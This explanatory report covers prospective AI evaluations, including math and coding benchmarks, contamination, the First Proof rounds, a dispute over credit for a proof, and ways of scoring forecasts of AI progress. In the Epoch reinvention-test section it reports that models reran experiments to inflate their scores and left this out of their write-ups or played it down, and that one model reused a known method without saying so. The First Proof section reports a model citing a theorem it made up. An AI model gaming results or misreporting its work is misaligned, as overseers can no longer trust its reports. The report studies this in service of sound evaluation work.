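Mathematics contests allow something fairly close to a prospective test. Their organisers write new problems every year and keep them secret until the contest, so a model finished before then can't have trained on them. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests held that year. The project's software collects the problems and official answers, asks each model for solutions, and checks the final answers.

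Contest problems don't stay uncontaminated for long, because people post solutions online soon after a contest and the next generation of models may train on them. Contests also test only short problems that somebody has already solved, and the best models have little room left to improve there. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal.

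Programming offers a larger supply of new problems. LiveCodeBench, which started in 2024, collected problems from programming-contest websites and recorded their release dates, so that evaluators could limit a model's test to problems newer than its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench reported that a DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that LeetCode, one of those sites, had published since September 2023, and suggested that the model may have trained on the older ones.

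A drop like this can have other causes. The newer problems may be harder, or there may be too few of them to give a stable score. In real software projects, a task may also depend on a tool that changed after the cutoff, so the model fails because its knowledge is out of date.

Comparing models with different cutoffs helps to separate these explanations. Suppose one model's training data end in June and another's in December. The first solves 60% of the spring problems and 40% of the autumn ones, while the second solves 62% and 58%. The second model's data cover both seasons, so its 4-point drop probably reflects harder problems. The other 16 points of the first model's drop would then be related to its cutoff, though the scores can't show whether it had memorised the spring answers or had missed what changed over the summer. In LiveCodeBench, the drop appeared mainly on problems from LeetCode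 rather than the other sites, which fits memorisation better than outdated knowledge.

Newer collections use real bug reports from GitHub, as SWE-bench does. *SWE-rebench* (2025) adds fresh tasks automatically and runs every model itself, with the same prompts and the same simple agent software. This shared setup is good for comparing models, but it may underrate one that works best with its own company's software. Each model is run five times, since it may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. *SWE-MERA* (Adamenko, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) found about 10,000 potential tasks for a similar collection and had 728 available when it was published.

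These collections are fresh but not quite prospective, because the checks for each task generally come from a programmer's finished fix, which is already online when evaluators test the model. Evaluators still have to trust the model's stated training cutoff and keep the model from finding the fix on the web, as in the early forecasting tests that used past questions. They could instead freeze a model and wait for programmers to report and fix new bugs, but they would have to wait again for every new model.

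### When the answer key is wrong

New problems have been checked less than old ones, so their answer keys are more likely to contain mistakes. In programming, the key is usually a set of automated tests that a solution must pass. Adamenko and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 31% of the fixes that passed on SWE-bench did so because the tests were inadequate.

Correcting a benchmark can change both scores and rankings, as happened with HumanEval, the set of short programming exercises that ERNIE could reproduce almost in full. In 2023, researchers released HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many checks, and found mistakes in some of HumanEval's official solutions. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT under the old checks beat it under the new ones.

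After a correction, organisers have to rescore everyone, as epidemic hubs do when hospital counts change. This is easy if they have kept every answer, but with only the total scores they must rerun the old models, some of which companies may have withdrawn.

Corrections to a test also depend on who looks for the mistakes. A developer has much more reason to check the answers its model was marked wrong on than those it got right by luck, so the corrections it finds will tend to raise its scores. The HumanEval corrections lowered scores because the researchers were looking for faulty programs that had passed.

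### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. They had already solved each one, with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) explains that AI systems are now so good at searching the literature that it is hard to tell whether a system solved a problem or found an existing solution. The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and made them readable on 13 February, after the public had spent about a week with the questions.

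AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but nobody could be sure how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

The organisers ran the tests for the second batch themselves, in June, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with proofs of up to eight pages, and deposited a statement beforehand of how new and difficult each problem was. A referee checked each human proof. Each AI system then had 24 hours to work on all ten problems without human help. The systems could use only publicly available models, which excluded the companies' strongest internal ones.

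About 30 experts graded the solutions under animal code names such as Ocelot and Badger, with two or three referees per solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers told referees who were unsure about an error to count it as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to see the correction.

A third batch followed in October, with new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that the referees now penalized wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they couldn't solve it.

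| System | Solved in June | Cost in June | Solved in October | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, from a mostly academic team | 6 | $3,186 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone (GPT-5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | $117 | 7 | $36 |
| UCLA's system | 5 | $4,799 | not tested | |
| Princeton's system | 1 | $1,014 | not tested | |
| Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | not tested | | 0 | about $2,000 |

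ProofCouncil's June total depends on whether it gets credit for a problem on which it submitted nothing because OpenAI's servers returned errors. The organisers thought it could plausibly have solved that problem flawlessly without the errors, since OpenAI's model alone did. They announced in October that ProofCouncil had improved by two problems, which implies that they now count seven for June.

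Ten problems are enough to show that Humanize was far behind, but not to separate the leaders. Suppose ProofCouncil solved everything that GPT-6 Astra did in October, plus two more. If two equally good systems took the test and exactly two problems were solved by only one of them, the same system would solve both half the time. The improvement since June is also hard to interpret, because the problems changed along with the models.

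The choice of problems may have favoured some systems. Before the June test, the organisers tried the problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and ordinary GPT-5.5, and none solved any of the final ten. Princeton's system, which also had technical faults, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it started from a model that had already failed every problem. The other three systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers had not tried.

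An unpublished problem can also be close to a published one. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, solved a problem about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years, then contributed a variant of it. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the published solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, and that anyone else might need years. Three AI systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two of them reused the proof's labels without citing it. Adapting a published proof is a useful skill, but a very different one from solving the original problem.

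Other results are better evidence of original work. ProofCouncil solved a problem about random heat flow using a different method from the human proof, and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless. On a geometry problem, by contrast, OpenAI's model made up a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The problem asked only for a proof, so an automatic check of the final answer could not have caught this.

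Expert grading is expensive, and some verdicts were borderline. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put ProofCouncil's June score at six or seven and OpenAI's at four or five. First Proof also tests only the last stage of research, after someone has found a good question and the right concepts for it. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing the earlier stages.

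### Can a test problem stay private?

Once someone sends a problem to a company's model, the company has a copy. Before the February round, the mathematicians tried their questions on Google's and OpenAI's models with data sharing turned off. They understood that Google would still keep the text for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, or longer in some cases. The text contained no solutions, but the questions alone would help a company, since its staff could solve them or train a model on similar ones.

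For the second batch, the organisers allowed preliminary tests only under zero data retention, where the company promises not to store the text. OpenAI didn't offer this for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the organisers left that model out of these tests. They also asked contributors not to discuss the problems with any other AI system, and not to work for AI companies between March and September.

Zero retention still depends on the company keeping its promise, which outsiders can't easily check. First Proof limits the harm from a broken promise by using each problem once and then publishing it. Organisers can avoid the risk by running an open-weight model on their own machines, because they then don't have to send the problems to the company.

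FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems kept by Epoch AI, shows the risks of reusing private problems. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that OpenAI paid for it and has access to some of the problems and solutions. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but readers comparing OpenAI's score with a rival's have to trust that it didn't.

### Problems that nobody has solved

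Open problems don't have to be kept secret, because nobody has the answers. The proof assistant Lean can also do much of the grading, since it checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems the same software and a budget of $300 per problem, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

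The test was built because companies usually announce their successes without saying how many problems they tried, what the work cost, or how much mathematicians guided the system. A fixed list of problems deals with all of this. It doesn't fully deal with contamination, because much of a solution may already exist in the literature even if nobody has put the parts together. Whether combining those parts counts as copying or legitimate research is often a matter of judgement.

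OpenAI's October 2026 release included the total number of problems attempted. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. It fully solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so even this kind of score can change after publication.

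The 9% can't be compared with the 3% on the Erdős problems, because Bloom picked those problems for their interest and difficulty, and OpenAI's list was different. OpenAI also published its prompts for only ten of the results, which makes it hard to repeat the test on another company's model.

Solving an open problem is about the best evidence that an AI system can go beyond what people know. A failure is much less informative, because nobody knows how hard the problem is or whether current methods could solve it. A model could improve a great deal and still score zero, and then the score may jump. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports such a jump on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Each solved problem also drops out of the test for every later model.

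### The Navier–Stokes dispute

An open problem can still have an unpublished partial solution, and an AI company may be able to see it. That possibility is at issue in a dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

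Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had announced solutions to several closely related problems. They had used various AI models, including OpenAI's. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. According to Live Science, he considered the method a telling clue because almost nobody else seemed to be using it.

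OpenAI says it began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, had been solved. It set its agents to work on all the Millennium problems that were still open. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released. OpenAI initially said it was unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. In a firmer statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, it said Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the system. The pair made their main breakthrough during those two months, in mid-August, but had been working on the project for most of a year.

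The similarity between the two Navier–Stokes approaches proves little because, according to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on an earlier strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On a related problem, the Euler equations, OpenAI's system used a completely different method from the pair's and proved a different result.

The rumours may have mattered even if no data leaked. Hearing that somebody has solved a famous problem is a good reason to spend a lot of computing power on it, and OpenAI says the rumours partly inspired its effort. Participants in an ordinary test are not told which questions can feasibly be answered.

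The proof is correct regardless of who is right about its origins, and it goes well beyond what the pair had released, so copying can't explain all of it. It is harder to say how much the system did unaided, because no outsider recorded its training data beforehand. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Anyone who writes sealed test problems has the same worry, so the First Proof contributors' promise to keep theirs away from ordinary chatbots looks sensible.

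### Reinventing a recent discovery

Evaluators can also compare a model's work with a published discovery that is too recent for the model to have learned about in training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared their improvements with SDPO's.

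Neither Sol nor Fable came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared results at similar training times and removed improvements that came from breaking the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Fable's method did not improve performance.

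Both models inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a good score. Fable's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A test that relied on the models' own reports would have missed this, so Epoch's staff had to review the work by hand.

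The test went out of date before Epoch finished writing it up, because two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra searched the code it was given for the term "SDPO" and built its method on a partial version of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. It got the highest score of any model, which Epoch attributes mostly to memory.

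The contaminated runs were still useful. Astra and Fable 5.1 knew the method but failed to match the original result, and the older Fable 5 also failed when Epoch gave it the paper. The models evidently had trouble carrying out the idea as well as finding it, which the original test could not have shown. But this is one discovery in one field, and some methods are much easier to find by chance than others. Epoch plans to repeat the test, and will need a new discovery whenever the models already know the last one. It could use each discovery for longer by asking researchers for their results before publication, as CASP does.

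## Can forecasts of AI progress be scored in the same way?

Forecasts of AI progress can be scored against later events, as influenza forecasts are, so they need no answer key. But influenza forecasts are scored against the number of hospital patients, which doesn't depend on whether anyone is forecasting. AI forecasts usually predict a result on a particular test, and the testers may change the test, find a mistake in their calculations, or discover that the newest models are too capable for the test to measure.

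### What a forecast has to specify

The forecast "AI will soon do a programmer's job" can hardly be wrong, because it leaves open which job, how well and when. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a much better question, which asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The institute tied the question to figures from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, so the forecasts can be checked against a named measure. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

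A forecast like this also needs a rule for changes to the measure. Between January and March 2026, METR changed its collection of tasks, its testing software and its statistics. A forecaster who wrote only "according to METR" would not have said which version should count.

### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the scores. The table covers four questions about AI benchmarks and shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

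| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad result almost four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups did badly. On a yes-or-no question, their probabilities would get Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The four rows probably count as closer to one surprise than four, since they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected.

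Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were less so, which helps explain how they kept up with the experts overall. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

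Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts greatly improved accuracy, as it does in epidemic hubs, but the median didn't beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. Still, anyone scoring forecasts of AI progress should include the trend rule as a baseline.

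Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the tournament can't show whether the pessimists or the optimists about 2100 deserve more trust. Its next large set of answers is due in 2030. The answer to one question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. This makes the question easy to score, but forecasters are then partly predicting Bostrom's opinions.

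Forecasts over a single year have gone better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a survey in which more than 400 entrants predicted developments in 2025. Their median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The organiser, who chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

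### A panel that keeps asking

A one-off tournament can't show how forecasts change as evidence arrives. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's follow-up survey, LEAP, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute plans to run it for three years. The fourth wave covered AI research and company valuations, the eighth AGI, and the ninth major risks.

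Like a forecast hub, LEAP runs regular rounds, but a hub asks about the same quantities each time, while LEAP mostly asks about new ones. The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. Forecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nobody can score these forecasts before 2040, and someone will then have to judge which level AI has reached.

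The same wave included a question that could be checked much sooner. Forecasters predicted the longest 80% "time horizon" that METR would report by the end of 2026. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

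The public's median was out of date in less than three weeks, and the other two medians were nearly out of date, with more than seven months left. This looks like another underestimate, although a full score would need each person's range as well as the medians. The survey also stayed open until 11 May, so the last people to answer could have seen the new record, an advantage that an epidemic hub's deadline is meant to prevent.

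A distant deadline can hide how wrong a forecast was. In LEAP's first report, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026. Scored as a yes-or-no question, the 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 whether the solution came in 2026 or 2039. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve such a problem that year. That forecast would score about 0.90.

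LEAP also relies on votes for things that no test measures. One question asks whether more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree, and 2050 as the likely year if it does.

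Forecasts of how a panel will vote are easy to misread as probabilities. An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. Suppose a forecaster is certain that 60% will choose slow, 30% moderate and 10% rapid. That forecaster thinks rapid progress has no chance of winning the vote, not a 10% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report presented such percentages as probabilities. The institute revised the report after critics objected, and a writer called titotal published a full explanation of the mistake.

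### Projecting when AI would match superforecasters

In October 2025, ForecastBench's organisers, Bastani and colleagues, projected that language models would match superforecasters on the benchmark in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The best model's Brier score was then 0.020 worse than the superforecasters', and they assumed that the leading models would keep improving by about 0.016 a year. In January 2026 the institute brought the date forward to October 2026, and in July it announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

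They also projected parity separately for the two kinds of question, in June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both dates are earlier than the overall projection of November, even though the overall score is the average of the scores on the two kinds. This is probably because different models led on each kind (o3 on datasets and GPT-4.5 on markets), while overall parity required one model to do well on both. The interval for market questions began in March 2025, seven months before the projection appeared, so it included months that had already passed without parity.

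If July 2026 is the outcome, the overall projection was four months late and well inside its interval. The weighted interval score that epidemic hubs use works for dates too. With one 95% interval 25 months wide, the score is

$$\frac{0.5\times 4+0.025\times 25}{1.5}=1.75\text{ months}$$

That is a good result for a straight line. It also compares well with the forecasts from LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The comparison isn't exact, because beating the score is harder than matching it, but the trend line again looks hard to improve on.

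Whether the July result is the right one for scoring the projection depends on what "parity" means. Bastani and colleagues projected from the record of language models given simple instructions and no access to news. The system that came closest in July was Cassi AI's, which searches for information and combines several models. A reader who takes the projection to be about a single model with simple instructions could reasonably call it unresolved. The July announcement also counted systems as having reached parity if their scores were not significantly worse than the humans', a standard that a system can meet before it has fully caught up.

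One superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment also warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Any forecast about the first system to pass a threshold has this problem, because the outcome depends partly on how many systems are tested. Requiring the same system to pass again on new questions would remove most of the luck.

The human score is an extrapolation from forecasts made in July 2024. If people are still ahead in the new human round that the Forecasting Research Institute plans to run, the July verdict will be wrong in much the same way as an early hospital count. This could improve the projection's score. If parity turned out to have arrived in January 2027, the error would be two months instead of four, and the score would fall to about 1.1.

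The fairest approach is probably to score the projection twice. The first score would use the leaderboard as it stood on a fixed date, since the forecasters were extending that leaderboard. The second would use a contest like Metaculus's, where people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, because that is closer to what readers care about.

Some disagreements can be settled regardless of these choices. Bastani and colleagues began with two public guesses about how long AI would need to match top forecasters. Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen said one or two. Cowen was much closer on any reasonable reading of the evidence.

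### When the measure is revised

METR's time horizon is among the most popular targets for forecasts of AI progress, and its revisions are unusually well documented. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task of length $t$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

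Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the measure. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because a task was confusing or had faulty scoring. It also switched to different testing software, which made little difference. The results for four models, in minutes, were:

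| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Suppose two people had forecast whether any model released by the end of August 2025 would reach a three-hour horizon, one giving it a 30% chance and the other 70%. GPT-5 had the longest horizon of the models released by then. Its horizon is 2 hours 18 minutes in the old version, so the answer is no, and the Brier scores are 0.09 for the first person and 0.49 for the second. In the new version, the same model's horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes, so the answer is yes and the scores swap. Three hours is within the margin of error in both versions, so neither estimate settles the question.

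The revision also changes forecasts. Since 2023, the longest horizon had doubled every 165 days in the old version and every 131 days in the new one. Extending the trend for a year from Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 22 hours with the old figures and 37 hours with the new. A researcher testing this method on past data would have to use the figures available at the time, as with hospital counts.

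The comparison with hospital counts is limited because late reports bring a count closer to the true number of patients, while METR acknowledges that its new tasks changed the quantity being measured. METR also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

Other revisions are ordinary corrections. In March, METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Forecasts could sensibly be scored with corrections like this one but without new tasks. That would require the old version to continue, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that it stopped at models from November 2025. The page still displays both versions, with a dated list of updates.

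For the strongest models, passing more tasks can also lower the horizon estimated from the fitted curve. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. This happened because the extra passes made the curve steeper, which moved the 50% point to shorter tasks. Someone who had bet on a horizon above ten hours would have lost the bet as a result of the model's better performance on easy tasks.

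Contamination is also a worry because about 15% of the tasks are public. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result, because almost all of it comes from a handful of optimisation tasks, a type of work Opus 4.6 does particularly well.

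A forecast can also go beyond what its measure can reliably cover. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and most likely between 15 and 40. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed that it would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a limit below almost all of Cotra's original range.

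On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The longer tasks may make it possible to score Cotra's forecast in some way, but METR's measure did not include those tasks when Cotra made the forecast. Cotra also doubts whether very long tasks have a natural length, because people can divide a month's work among themselves much more easily than an hour's.

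Forecasting the rate of growth may be safer than forecasting the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times of the horizons changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. However, that analysis kept the tasks fixed, and METR's new tasks in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

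Equal growth in time horizon doesn't always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a score based on ratios would treat them the same because both are tenfold increases.

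### Evidence that stays inside companies

Some of the most important claims about AI progress depend on information that outsiders can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually good access to one company. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team studied internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys over 11 weeks, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively guessed that help from AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

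If someone had forecast that a leading company would reach 1.5 times its earlier pace by October 2026, METR's main estimate would make that forecast right. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, which would make the forecast wrong. Outsiders can't settle this by redoing the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

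Forecasters could agree to accept METR's published conclusion, as hubs accept a health agency's count. They would have to specify METR's own document, because summaries of it differ. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the article's opening summary did not limit this to well-defined tasks. Forecasters would also depend on Anthropic letting METR back in, whereas hospitals report every week.

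Private evidence can change an answer that seemed settled. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen the confidential version agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Internal data can also suggest slower progress than public tests do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations convert scores from another index into METR's units, and office work is messier than METR's tasks, so the gap doesn't show that either set of numbers is wrong. But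 a forecast that AI will do "week-long tasks" could be right by one measure and badly wrong by the other.

### Forecasts and scenarios

METR's assessment quickly changed other people's predictions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define it as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so somebody would have to judge what it would have preferred. If 2027 ends without such a system, the forecasters could also argue that a new law or an agreement between companies had counted as a substantial deliberate slowdown.

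Epidemiologists would call this prediction a scenario projection, not a forecast, because it applies only under a stated condition. Scenarios suit longer periods, when a new variant or government restrictions could change the course of an epidemic. A forecast may also prompt governments to impose restrictions that then make the forecast wrong, and an alarming forecast about AI could have the same effect.

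Evaluators can still learn from a projection when its assumed conditions come roughly true. In 2021 a US scenario hub projected that the Delta variant would cause a resurgence of COVID-19. The resurgence came, but it was much faster and larger than the hub's combined projection. Reich and colleagues found no clear departure from the assumed conditions, so the error probably came from the models.

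Organisers can score a conditional forecast by cancelling it if the condition doesn't occur, as prediction markets do when they refund bets. This keeps the scoring fair but leaves most of the answers unscored. In LEAP's ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, many of the risk forecasts were conditional on particular scenarios of AI progress. The forecasts for scenarios that don't happen will never be scored.

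Forecasters can avoid cancellation by also giving a probability for the condition. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance of a major slowdown, a 60% chance of superhuman AI researchers by a certain date without one, and a 20% chance with one. The overall probability is

$$0.75\times 0.60+0.25\times 0.20=0.50$$

That 50% can be scored whatever governments do, and so can the 25% if the forecaster defined a slowdown beforehand. The same approach works for investment. LEAP's fourth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, included a separate question on AI infrastructure spending. If a capability arrives later than forecast, evaluators can check whether spending was also behind forecast.

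Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy would do. Alexander's example is the question of whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. Voters might elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy could be right even if the Democrats do no harm. Likewise, governments might restrict AI because it is advancing unusually fast. Forecasters could then correctly predict rapid progress under the restrictions, even though the restrictions slowed it.

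To measure an effect like that, researchers would need to see the same year with and without the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. Alexander thinks the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and the real world, but nobody has shown that yet.

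## What would an evaluation hub for AI capabilities need?

A hub for AI capabilities would need rules on most of the same matters as an epidemic hub, and a few more because its entrants are commercial products that keep changing. In the illustrative protocol below, whose numbers are all invented, the hub runs a monthly round of new tasks, open to AI companies and outside teams.

### An example protocol

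Researchers and engineers outside the competing companies write the tasks, using their own unfinished work. Every month, 50 projects contribute ten yes-or-no questions each. A software team might supply ten code changes and ask whether each will pass tests the team has not yet run. A chemistry laboratory might describe ten planned reactions and ask whether each will yield more than 50%. A second expert checks that each question is clear. AI systems can run code or do calculations before they state a probability. The results arrive after the deadline for submitting forecasts, so nobody has to guard an answer key.

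These questions test judgement about technical work more than the ability to do it. The hub could add a few long tasks, such as writing a program, but it would have to report those results separately because the tasks need a different scoring method.

Contributors also need a reason to take part. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a testing programme that the US standards agency launched in July 2026. Outside organisations supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and in return they learn how well leading models do on their own problem.

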